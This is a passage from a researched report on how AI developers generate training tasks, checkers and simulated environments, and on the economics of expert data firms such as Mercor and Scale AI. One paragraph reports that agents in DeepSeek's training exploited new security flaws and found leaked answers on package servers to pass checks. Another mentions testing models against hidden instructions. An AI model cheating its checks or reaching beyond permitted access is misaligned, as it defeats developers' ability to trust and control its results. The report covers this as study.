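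For the search tasks, an agent picked an obscure person, place or thing from the web, researched it and wrote a question with an answer. Other agents tried to answer the question, and another checked every answer by searching. DeepSeek kept a question only if the first agent's answer was right and all the others were wrong. As with Humanity's Last Exam, keeping only questions that models fail tends to raise the share of faulty ones. The checking agent has to catch these, and it may misread a source in the same way as the agent that wrote the question.

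### Generated tools, users and checkers

*DeepSeek-V3.2*'s general tasks needed the least human material. An agent received a category, such as planning a trip, and took the following steps:

1. It collected data from the web, such as hotels and their prices, and stored them in a database.
2. It wrote tools for looking things up in the database.
3. It wrote a simple task, a program that solved the task using only those tools, and another program that checked the solution.
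4. It revised the programs until the solution passed the check, then made the task harder and repeated the process.

One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total. Such tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. If a city had 20 hotels, 50 restaurants and 30 attractions, a planner could choose a hotel, an attraction, a lunch and a dinner for one day in about 1.5 million ways. The checking program only has to look up four prices and a few ratings.

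DeepSeek then had its model attempt each task 100 times and discarded those it never solved, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. This removes impossible tasks but not ones based on a mistake. If the agent misunderstood the meal limit when it wrote both the solution and the check, the solution would still pass, and the model in training would learn the same misunderstanding.

Many jobs also involve talking to someone, so developers simulate people. *MUA-RL* (2025) uses one model as the assistant, one as the user and one as the software the assistant operates. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives the simulated user the story behind the request, the conversation so far and the state of the database. Only the user can take some actions, such as logging in or restarting an engine, so the assistant has to learn to ask the user to take them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) shows the simulated user the assistant's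 replies but not its tool use, which a real customer wouldn't see either.

The tools can be real or simulated. For Kimi K2, released in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI gathered over 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated more than 20,000 others. One model simulated the tools' responses, and another checked each attempt against a rubric. *ASTRA* (2026) collected documents describing 19,036 tools from 1,585 servers. *SynthTools* (2025) uses models to generate everything, and offers 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments, with 79,925 checkable tasks.

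SynthTools reports 94% accuracy in simulating a tool's response. If errors were independent, all the responses in a ten-step task would be right only about 54% of the time. The real figure may be higher because SynthTools filters out unstable tools and can retry failed responses, but long tasks still need very reliable simulation. DeepSeek's method avoids this problem by using a real database.

Some of these projects advertise full automation. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a pipeline for training a research agent without costly human annotation. But the developers still choose what to automate, and they usually start from things that people have made. *K2-Horizon* can build an environment from just the name of an activity, such as flight booking, but it also draws on O\*NET, an American database of occupations, to cover economically useful work. *IQuest-Q1*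 (2026) uses public software tools, scientific documents, bug reports and code changes. It also turns working environments into new tasks by introducing faults.

### Does training on generated tasks help?

*DeepSeek-V3.2* includes two tests of its general tasks. In one, several models tried 50 tasks chosen at random. On the first attempt, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 34%, Gemini 3 Pro 51% and GPT-5 62%. A model can therefore write tasks that it usually fails. This is possible because it can build a task in stages from a solution it already has. Difficulty alone doesn't prove that a task is good, since a badly worded task is also hard.

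In the other, more informative test, the researchers trained a copy of DeepSeek-V3.2 by RL on the generated general tasks alone. Its results improved substantially on three outside tests of tool use, whose environments and tools had not appeared in training, so the generated tasks taught something that carried over to unfamiliar software. An earlier model trained by RL only on search and coding showed no such improvement on those tests.

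The comparison didn't include a model trained on tool-use tasks written by people, so it can't show whether generated tasks are as good. Planning a trip from a tidy database is also far simpler than the consulting projects that Mercor's teams invent, which come with a hundred or more files. In July 2026 Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build simulated companies with large codebases, support tickets and message threads, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Its investors evidently doubt that laboratories can already generate good enough simulations themselves.

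### Models trained to write tasks

DeepSeek now trains its models to make tasks as well as solve them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes rewarding the model for making tasks that are difficult and have no serious flaws in the problem, environment or checker. DeepSeek says its models are still far from perfect at making tasks.

For coding tasks, the company divides the work among several agents. One decides whether a project can run and be checked automatically, picks a starting point in its history and designs the task. Another sets up the environment and removes anything that gives away the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector agent reviews the task and the attempts for factual errors, checks that don't match the instructions, and opportunities to cheat. If it finds a fault, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes through the checks again. The agents do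 much the same writing, blind solving and reviewing as people at an expert data firm.

Much of the starting material comes from real use. DeepSeek's employees and partners use its latest model in their normal work and can choose to send back their sessions. The pipeline rebuilds the software they used, including specialised business systems, and turns reported failures into practice tasks. For coding, it favours sessions where the work was highly complex or the model did poorly. The employees and partners don't write any tasks, but their sessions show DeepSeek what professionals need and where the model falls short.

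DeepSeek used standard training methods for V4.1-Flash and credits better generated data and environments with essentially all of the gains. This strongly supports investing in task generation, though we can't tell from it how much the model would have improved without the employees' sessions. Training was also a severe test of the checkers, because agents sometimes exploited newly published security flaws or found leaked answers on servers that distribute software packages. DeepSeek had to restrict what the agents could reach, so it still needed security engineers even though task writing was automated.

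### Self-play

In self-play, a model improves by competing or cooperating with itself. This worked well in board games, where the rules allow endless positions and determine who wins. With language models, one copy sets problems and another solves them, but something has to take the place of the game's rules.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes short programs and sets itself three kinds of problem about them. Suppose a program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results. The model might have to predict the output for the list 1, 2, 3, which is 12. It might instead have to find a list that gives 12, or work out the program from a few inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs each program to get the true answer and rejects programs that are unsafe or give different results each time.

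The model earns a reward for solving problems and another for setting good ones. If $s$ is the share of attempts that solve a problem, the reward for setting it is

$$r_{\text{set}} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

The model earns a reward of 0.875 for setting a problem that is solved in one attempt out of eight, and nothing for one that is never solved. This favours problems that the model can solve only rarely, so the problems should get harder as it improves.

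The researchers trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The 7-billion-parameter coding version gained an average of 10.2 percentage points across coding and mathematics tests. It gained 15.2 points on mathematics, although this training used only code. The general version of the same size gained 7.0 points on average. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The smallest model stopped improving after about 200 training steps, while the others kept improving. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points.

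R-Zero, from the same year, does not use the interpreter. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes mathematics problems, and another, the solver, answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. If a share $p$ of the solver's answers agree with it, the challenger's reward is $1 - 2|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, before a penalty for repetitive problems. Five matching answers out of ten give a reward of 1, and nine give 0.2.

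Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.5 points on mathematics tests over three rounds of this training, mostly in the first round. Meanwhile, the share of problems on which the most common answer was correct fell from 79% to 63%. This is a weakness of the method, because the most common answer is more likely to be wrong on harder problems, and RL then rewards that mistake.

Both experiments relied mainly on Qwen models and standard mathematics tests. Shao and colleagues had already shown that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could gain over 20 points on such a test with random rewards. Some of the improvement from self-play may therefore come from drawing out abilities the model already had, and the small gain for Llama fits this explanation. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees also said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less, which raises doubt about how far such training can go.

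Later researchers have tried to keep self-play from stalling by bringing in information from outside the model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small number of human-labelled examples to R-Zero's method. With these, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 3 points higher on mathematics than with R-Zero alone. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives both copies of the model a search engine. One copy writes questions by looking up facts and combining them, and its reward for simple questions falls as the other copy improves. Training requires no human-written questions or answers, although people wrote much of what the search engine finds.

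*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, which has no single right answer to vote on. A built-in judge could extend self-play beyond mathematics and code. But a judge from the same model is likely to miss the same faults, so only an outside test can show whether the answers have improved.

### Learning from consequences

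*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) predicts that models will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, wrote it with Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They say that human data is approaching its limits in mathematics, coding and science, because developers have used most of the high-quality material or soon will. They also argue that a model that imitates people can't learn something nobody has discovered yet.

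One example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for writing mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

Silver and Sutton also object that experts today usually grade an answer by reading it, without seeing what would happen if someone followed it. A cook who reads a recipe may reject an unusual cake that tasters would love. If the cook's opinion sets the reward, the model can't learn to make that cake. Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on measurements from the world instead, such as exam results or a person's heart rate. Users would still set the goal. For someone who wanted to get fitter, a system might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the mixture if the user was dissatisfied.

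The argument is convincing where results come quickly and have a clear cause, as when a program crashes or a programmer rejects a suggested line. In many professional tasks, results come slowly or have unclear causes. A badly drafted contract clause may cause no trouble for ten years, or ever, and a good lawyer can lose a case because of the facts. Suppose one way of handling a type of lawsuit wins 55% of the time and another wins 50%. A developer would need the results of about 1,600 cases handled each way to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. GRPO would also need several attempts at the same case, but a client can go to trial only once.

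Silver and Sutton accept that real-world results take time, citing the trials a new drug still has to go through. They see this as a possible safety benefit because it could slow down AI systems that improve themselves. Developers could use faster signals, such as whether a client accepts a draft, but this brings back the problem of rewarding what looks good. Expert judgement is useful where results are slow because experts can predict consequences long before anyone can observe them.

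### Tasks that no program can check

Where DeepSeek had no reliable reward for training R1, as in writing, it relied on demonstrations made with human annotators and used RL only briefly. DeepSeek-V3.2 later learned to handle general requests using a model judge with a separate rubric for each prompt. Kimi K2 compared its own answers using rubrics, some written by people, and Moonshot AI kept updating the model's ability to judge with results from checkable tasks. The hope is that a model that learns to recognise correct mathematics will also become a better judge of essays. This is plausible but hard to confirm without people who judge essays well.

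Mathematical proofs are a more convincing case. For DeepSeekMath-V2, experts first graded proofs written by a model, and DeepSeek used the grades to train a model judge. In the last two rounds of training, models produced all the new grades by checking each proof many times and then checking the resulting criticisms. An experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that used this data and reward method reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. However, proofs have an agreed standard of correctness and can be checked for errors step by step, which is less true of legal advice and slide decks.

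*QUEST* (2026) trained research agents entirely on generated tasks that come closer to office work, including writing reports with citations, and used rubrics arranged as trees. Its largest model, with 35 billion parameters, did best overall among recent open models on eight benchmarks and approached or beat some closed ones. This shows that generated tasks can improve research and report writing as measured by those benchmarks, but not that a professional would find the reports more useful. For work whose value depends on an expert's judgement, none of these results shows that a model can improve without people who supply or check the standard.

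### The human input that remains

Some developers deliberately keep experts at the start of the process. For *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering, experts review scenarios from the semiconductor industry, and a pipeline then expands these into environments and tasks. The table shows what people still contribute to the main methods. Every method also uses a base model that learned mostly from human text, and self-play has come closest to removing all other human input.

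| Method | Base-model text | Seed problems | Code and tests | Checker | Choice of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | mostly human | exam and contest problems | existing bugs and their tests | program using recorded answers or tests | developer |
| Software repair, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* | mostly human | bug reports from GitHub | programmers' fixes and tests | programmers' tests | developer |
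| General tool use, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* | mostly human | a task category and web data | none, a model writes them | program written by a model | developer |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | mostly human | sessions and failures from real use | public repositories | tests written and inspected by models | developer, guided by users' work |
| *Absolute Zero* | mostly human | one trivial program | Python interpreter | running the code | developer (code) |
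| R-Zero | mostly human | none | none | the model's most common answer | developer (mathematics) |
| *Dr. Zero* | mostly human | none | search engine and web pages | answers a model found by searching | developer (search questions) |
| Learning from consequences | mostly human | the user's goal | none | measured results and user feedback | user |

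## What do revenue, spending and hiring show about the demand for people?

Mercor, which sells expert work, sold far more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, which suggests that models have not yet replaced most of the experts who help to train them. Scale AI cut staff in 2025 and again in 2026, but it had lost several large customers after Meta bought a stake in it. Laboratories seem to be spending more on human data, though still much less than on computing. It is harder to tell whether each new model needs more human work, because sales also rise when prices go up or more companies start buying.

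### Mercor's sales

Most reports of Mercor's half-year results trace back to one article from 21 July 2026, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its reporters had seen financial documents showing gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of the year, 70% more than for the whole of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about $361 million. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarises the article but mistakes the 70% for growth over the same period a year earlier. Growth on that measure was much higher, at about 240% if Mercor earned half of its 2025 revenue by June of that year.

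Gross revenue is everything Mercor bills its customers, including the money it passes on to expert contractors. The contractors receive about two thirds of it according to 茄子, and 60% to 70% according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, relaying a Bloomberg report. Mercor therefore kept roughly $200 million of the $614 million for staff, computing and other costs.

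About 91% of Mercor's half-year revenue, or $559 million, came from developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Information points out that Mercor would be in trouble if one of its biggest customers switched to a rival. Meta suspended its contracts with Mercor after the March data breach and had not resumed them by July.

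Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said in July that the company's annualised revenue had reached $2 billion, double the level four months earlier. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. It can overstate a year's sales in this business, because laboratories cancel projects at short notice. In November Foody put the run rate at $3 billion, based on $250 million of sales in the latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026).

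Foody's July figure fits the financial documents. Sales in the first half averaged $102 million a month, which is plausible if they rose from about $83 million a month in early spring to $167 million in June. Mercor's payments to experts are also roughly consistent. Mercor reports average pay of just over $95 an hour, so the 2.5 million hours experts worked in the second quarter cost about $2.6 million a day. Foody said in a June interview that Mercor was paying experts over $3 million a day, according to Podcast Digest's *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility*, and by July Mercor's website listed $4 million. Nobody outside the company has published an audit of these numbers.

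In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (CNA, 2026), twice the valuation it had announced about a year earlier (Mercor, 2025). Some of the money went to employees who sold their shares, but Mercor has not said how much (Riley, 2026).

| Period | Figure for Mercor | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | gross revenue of about $361 million | calculated from documents seen by The Information |
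| October 2025 | valuation of $10 billion | Mercor |
| First half of 2026 | gross revenue of $614 million | documents seen by The Information |
| June 2026 | run rate of $2 billion a year | Foody |
| July 2026 | $4 million a day paid to experts | Mercor |
| November 2026 | run rate of $3 billion a year | Foody |
| November 2026 | valuation of $20 billion | Mercor, announcing its funding round |

Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion partly because they expect it to sell to businesses other than AI laboratories, which it has only begun to do. Jai Das, whose firm Sapphire Ventures invested in the round, told Riley that the leading laboratories had been the main buyers so far. He expects other businesses to buy expert data too, once open models are good enough for them to build on.

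### Why did Scale AI cut staff?

In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors, according to Jackson (2025), in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*. Scale made the cuts in the division that prepares training data for chatbots, which it reorganised from 16 teams into five.

Meta had bought 49% of Scale a month earlier, and OpenAI and Google then stopped working with Scale, according to mako's *מטא השקיעה בה מיליארדים*. OpenAI denied that it left because it feared Meta would see its trade secrets. Scale had also left confidential training material for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs files that anyone could open, which gave customers another reason to be wary.

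In a memo quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*, Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, blamed the layoffs on the company expanding its chatbot data business too quickly over the previous year and creating too many layers of management. He also mentioned shifts in market demand, but did not say what they were.

Losing customers probably hurt Scale more than a general fall in demand did. Foody said at the time that Mercor was getting a huge influx of work from customers leaving Scale. He had an interest in saying so, but Mercor's later sales support his claim. If laboratories had simply needed less human data, Scale's rivals would have had trouble growing too.

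Scale's revenue has been disappointing by its own standards. Bloomberg, as cited by mako, reported revenue of about $870 million for 2024 and a forecast of $2 billion for 2025. Livemint cites a *Forbes* projection of just over $1 billion for 2026. Some of that comes from software Scale builds for organisations such as the Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher, so its training data sales may be no higher than in 2024.

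In December 2026 Scale cut dozens more jobs, this time from the team that serves leading AI developers. It said it was still investing in this business and was reorganising the team to meet customers' changing needs. Less than five months earlier, in announcing a new chief executive, Scale AI (2026) had claimed that its data and software businesses were both gaining customers. That claim could be consistent with the cuts if the new customers were small or wanted a different kind of work. The December cuts are harder to explain than those of 2025. Meta's continued ownership of its stake may have contributed, but so may the change in what laboratories buy.

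Scale's troubles also make Mercor's growth harder to interpret. If Mercor had kept its sales at the June level for the rest of 2026, its total for the year would have been about $1.6 billion, some $1.25 billion more than in 2025. Scale's projected revenue for 2026 was about $1 billion below what it had once expected for 2025. In the extreme case, most of Mercor's growth could be business that Scale had hoped to win. The real share is probably smaller, since other competitors also reported more demand after the Meta deal, and Scale might have missed its forecast anyway.

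### General and specialist workers

In 2025 xAI dismissed general annotators from its in-house team and put more emphasis on specialists. This fits the broader move toward professional work, but one laboratory's decision can't show how quickly others are making the same change.

General work has not disappeared. In November 2026 a recruiter invited the science journalist John Horgan to join Mercor's network of "generalists", who write prompts and reference answers and grade models on general reasoning. Horgan reproduces the message in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026). An invitation doesn't guarantee work, so this shows only that Mercor still expected to need such people.

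The published numbers of workers are hard to compare because they count different things. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Livemint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. That figure includes everyone hired during the year, even people whose project ended within days. Mercor's figure for 2026 is also about 30,000, according to 凤凰网, but it counts only people at work in a given week, so the workforce may have grown considerably between 2025 and 2026.

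### More spending on environments

Laboratories increasingly buy RL environments as well as ratings of answers. Scale AI says nearly half of its new data training projects involve RL environments, a statement Inc. Russia dates to February 2026. The share of revenue could be much higher or lower than the share of projects. Scale made the claim while launching its own range of environments.

Small companies have grown quickly in this market. Halluminate, a San Francisco company with nine employees, builds environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Inc. Russia that annualised revenue had passed $50 million, based on a quarter's finished and paid-for work. He told the publication that customers included four of the five big American laboratories with closed models. He also says the company is profitable.

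At that rate, Halluminate earns over $5 million a year per employee, but that figure excludes the outside experts it relies on, so it is a poor guide to how much human labour environments need. Mercor also had sales of about $5 million per employee in June, with tens of thousands of contractors doing the work. At Halluminate, deal specialists who work in the industry wrote and checked the 88 tasks in a test it published in August, and Wu counts the company's network of experts among its strengths. In one task, a model had to amend a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings, and work out which instructions were still current. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% on the test.

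Wu estimates that environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving the best models, which would make them 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. The expert time needed for each environment could rise by the same factor, or it might not rise at all if models did the extra work. Wu gives no figures for hours, and his company benefits if customers believe that last year's environments are out of date.

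Large data firms are also buying companies that build training environments. In July 2026, Mercor announced its purchase of Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Deeptune had raised $43 million from investors four months earlier.

The largest reported budget for environments is Anthropic's. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Their interviewees said contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A dozen suppliers paid $10 million a quarter each would receive $480 million a year in total. If Anthropic spent $1 billion, it must have used more suppliers, signed some much larger contracts or built many of the environments itself.

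Laboratories seem to be making more of this material themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that substantially more work had recently been done in-house. In-house work doesn't appear in any supplier's revenue, so data firms' sales can fall even if laboratories use just as many experts.

Data firms have begun to spend heavily on models too. In November 2026 Foody said Mercor spent three times as much on inference (running models) as on employee salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). In June he had said that running Mercor's own AI agents cost more than its employees did.

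The November comparison of inference spending with salaries leaves out contractors. In July, Mercor had about 400 employees and was paying contractors at a rate of $1.46 billion a year. Inference spending at three times salaries would match that only if the average employee earned about $1.2 million a year, so Mercor almost certainly spends much more on experts than on running models. Its growing inference bill may mean that AI agents now do recruiting or checking that would otherwise require more employees.

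### How large is the bill next to computing?

OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on model training in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which relays a report by The Information. Mercor pays experts about $1.5 billion a year, which would be under 5% of the 2026 figure.

However, the 5% is not any laboratory's share of spending on people, because over 100 customers fund Mercor's payments, while the training budget is OpenAI's alone. OpenAI also pays other data firms and its own contractors, and it pays Mercor's margin on top of the experts' wages.

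The figures are more useful for setting an upper limit on OpenAI's payments to Mercor. At November's run rate, and if model developers still accounted for 91% of sales, Mercor would receive about $2.7 billion a year from all of them together. Even if OpenAI paid the whole amount, that would be under 9% of its planned training spending. We can't set a similar limit on its payments to everyone else, but they would have to be more than ten times the $2.7 billion to match that spending.

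Barber and Denain also conclude that spending on computing will far exceed spending on environments, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size. They used a projection that OpenAI would spend $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports that the company's training forecast at the time was also $19 billion. The newer forecast of $32 billion strengthens their conclusion.

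But spending on people doesn't seem to be shrinking relative to computing. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training that year, and its plan for 2026 was about three and a half times that. On the cautious estimate of $1.6 billion for 2026, Mercor's sales grew nearly four and a half times. Mercor took business from Scale, so sales for the whole industry must have grown more slowly than Mercor's, and could have grown faster or slower than OpenAI's training budget.

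Even if the human share of costs falls, people may be just as necessary. A laboratory can reuse an expert's rubric to grade any number of attempts, so if it runs more attempts, it will spend a larger share of its money on computing even though it hasn't found a substitute for the expert.

### The forecast that OpenAI would spend less on data

One report seems to show that OpenAI expects to need much less human data. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says the company's spending on training data is forecast to fall from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. It suggests this could mean a move to training on AI-generated data.

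The documents containing the forecast probably date from the second half of 2024, so "this year" means 2024. The article assigns OpenAI's estimated revenue of $4 billion to 2025. According to TechSpot, OpenAI earned $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, so the estimate fits 2024. The article also says that OpenAI used up only $340 million of cash in the first half of its most recent financial year, which would be hard to reconcile with the roughly $8 billion it used up in 2025.

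The forecast was made before laboratories began buying environments on a large scale, and the rest of it is also out of date. It put total spending through the end of the decade at $200 billion, of which 60% to 80%, or at most $160 billion, was for training and running models. By early 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, more than four times as much. Because the forecast was so far off on computing, there is little reason to trust its figure for data.

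Later evidence from other companies suggests higher spending. Anthropic discussed an environment budget five times the $200 million, and model developers paid Mercor $559 million in six months. We can't infer OpenAI's current budget from either figure. The old forecast also covers the cost of acquiring training data in general, which could include licences for existing text as well as payments to experts, so a fall in that total would not necessarily have meant less work for people.

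### Why rising revenue doesn't prove rising dependence

A data firm that charges for experts' time has revenue of

$$\text{number of buyers} \times \text{hours per buyer} \times \text{price per hour}$$

Revenue can grow even when each buyer uses fewer hours of human work. If the number of buyers doubles, each buyer uses 20% fewer hours, and the price per hour rises by 10%, revenue grows by 76% (2 × 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.76).

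Mercor's number of customers more than doubled in a year to over 100, according to NDTV. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more customers there, including Chinese model developers. Mercor's fundraising material also names financial companies such as Citi and Blue Owl as customers. But customers other than foundation-model developers accounted for only 9% of revenue in the first half of 2026, so new customers of this kind can't explain most of the revenue growth.

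Mercor is also keeping a growing share of its revenue. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子. If contractors' pay was the only direct cost and the newer margin applied to the whole first half of 2026, Mercor paid contractors about $411 million in that half-year, 56% more than the $264 million it paid in all of 2025. Revenue rose by 70% between the same two periods.

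Mercor expects this gap to widen, with a margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Under the same assumption, contractors would receive 44 cents of each dollar of sales in 2030, compared with 67 cents in mid-2026. Revenue could therefore grow by about half without any increase in the total Mercor pays people. Mercor made this forecast while looking for investors, who would like to see higher margins.

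Hours of expert work would be a better guide to demand than revenue, but they would still not show how much laboratories depend on experts. A laboratory might buy twice as many hours because experts have become essential to its best model, or because it is training twice as many specialist models. It could distinguish these cases by training two copies of a model, one on tasks written by experts and one on tasks written by models, and comparing their results on unpublished professional work. If the copies did equally well, the laboratory could probably stop buying the expert tasks.

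## How long will people stay in the loop?

Most people on either side of this question expect models to learn the tasks that experts teach them today. They disagree about whether harder tasks will keep replacing those, and whether models will eventually learn new work without anyone writing tasks for it.

### The main forecasts

Suppliers expect demand to grow. Brendan Foody of Mercor says demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable, according to PYMNTS. He reasons that every job will need its own reliable AI agent, and that people with experience of the job must train and test it. CBS News' *AI is being taught how to do your job* reports that he also sees AI training as the career of the future. Edwin Chen of Surge AI predicts that AI training will become one of the most prestigious professions, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports. Both men sell this work,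 and Foody made his argument about demand while announcing a funding round.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, told CBS News that companies will employ few people to train AI compared with the number it replaces. He and Foody disagree less than they seem to, because AI training could grow for a decade and still do little for unemployment. CBS News also cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could force 11 million American workers into new careers by 2035. About 30,000 people work for Mercor in a given week, and even ten times as many would be under 3% of those 11 million.

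Al Bayan reports that other economists, whom it doesn't name, expect the need for experts to fall as models improve. Gândul's *„Cea mai bine plătită meserie din lume” este pe cale de dispariție*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that software took over ordinary data labellers' simpler tasks, experts took the complex ones, and many labellers lost their work. The lawyers and doctors who replaced them could lose their work in the same way.

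Some researchers expect commissioned data to become unnecessary. Silver and Sutton think models will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, expects automated AI research to produce both the training tasks and a better way of learning from them. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, is more doubtful. He argues that laboratories wouldn't pay for data one skill at a time if they expected models to soon learn new work by themselves.

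### Do the tasks disappear or get harder?

Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor. Her corrections became unnecessary within about a week, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* podcast. It took a few weeks, according to Al Bayan. Perez Sands has since moved to sales.

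Her account suggests that a model stopped making the mistakes she was paid to correct, but we can't tell why. Contractors rarely know which model they are working on or when the laboratory replaces it, so she may have seen the effect of other people's corrections or of a new model. Pretraining data also includes a lot of Portuguese and fiction, so her corrections may have brought out an ability the model already had. A rare tax rule could take much longer to teach because it would appear in little of that data.

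Tasks become less useful for training as models improve, because a model learns nothing more through reinforcement learning from a task it always passes. A laboratory with a weaker model may still want the old tasks, but only until it can use a leading model to generate the material instead, as ChinaTalk points out.

Data firms therefore have to keep replacing their tasks with harder ones, but it isn't clear how much of that work needs people. Jerry Wu of Halluminate says that complexity must double every six to eight months, which can mean longer sequences of actions, harder reasoning or more files (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). A model could add a hundred routine emails to a simulated acquisition in minutes, but making the reasoning harder usually takes someone who knows where analysts go wrong.

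The mistakes agents made in Halluminate's August test differ in the same way. Some agents relied on instructions that later messages had replaced. A program could produce many more tasks that test for this mistake by changing an instruction late in an email thread. Other agents used the wrong method of analysis, and an experienced professional may have to say which method suits a particular deal.

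In a few fields, tasks might get harder without an expert's help. E.env's *Environments for intelligence that adapts* describes trading tasks that a program generates from real market data. The company claims that markets never become too easy, because successful traders use up the opportunities they find. But profits over a few days depend partly on luck, and most professions have no daily public record of who was right.

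The claim that human work moves to harder tasks fits the industry's history, from tagging images to writing rubrics, but it fits the workers' experience less well. The people who tagged images mostly didn't become the lawyers who write rubrics, and Perez Sands didn't move on to harder tasks either. Nolan, in *An Existential Threat to Organized Labor's Ability to Help People*, cites a case from Josh Dzieza's reporting in which Mercor cut pay for the same tasks from $30 an hour to $16. The cut may reflect a surplus of applicants more than a fall in the value of the tasks, but the workers earn less either way.

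There are also fewer people who can do the harder tasks. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for testing whether hidden instructions can mislead a model. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes him as saying there are "only so many top red teamers in the world", meaning people skilled at attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

Automation could also reduce the future supply of experts. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, believes about ten people with AI could do most of what 35 did when he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He is concerned about the people who learn by doing that work. If junior economists and lawyers no longer get such work, data firms may find fewer senior ones to recruit in 15 years.

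### How fast would models have to take over?

Wu's estimate can be turned into a rough test of whether human hours will rise or fall. Suppose that the work in each new task, measured in the hours people would need to make it without help from models, doubles every seven months. It then grows by a factor of $2^{12/7}$, or about 3.3, in a year. If the number of new tasks stays the same and models take over a share $a$ of the remaining human work during the year, then

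$$\frac{\text{human hours next year}}{\text{human hours this year}} = 3.3 \times (1 - a)$$

Human hours fall only if $a$, the share of the work that models do, is more than about 70%. For example, a firm might make 1,000 tasks that each take people ten hours, or 10,000 hours in total. A year later, each task takes about 33 hours. If models do half of that work, people work about 16,400 hours, which is more than before. If models do 70%, people work about 9,800.

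| Work per task doubles every | Yearly growth | Takeover needed, same number of tasks | Takeover needed, twice as many tasks each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.0 times | 75% | 88% |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 70% | 85% |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 65% | 82% |
| 12 months | 2.0 times | 50% | 75% |

Experts could spend about as long on each task as before while doing a much smaller share of it. If models took over 70% of the remaining work every year, then after three years each task would contain about 350 hours of work, and people would do less than ten of those hours, or under 3%.

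The weakest assumption is that human effort grows as fast as complexity. If it doesn't grow at all, automating even a small share of the work reduces total human hours.

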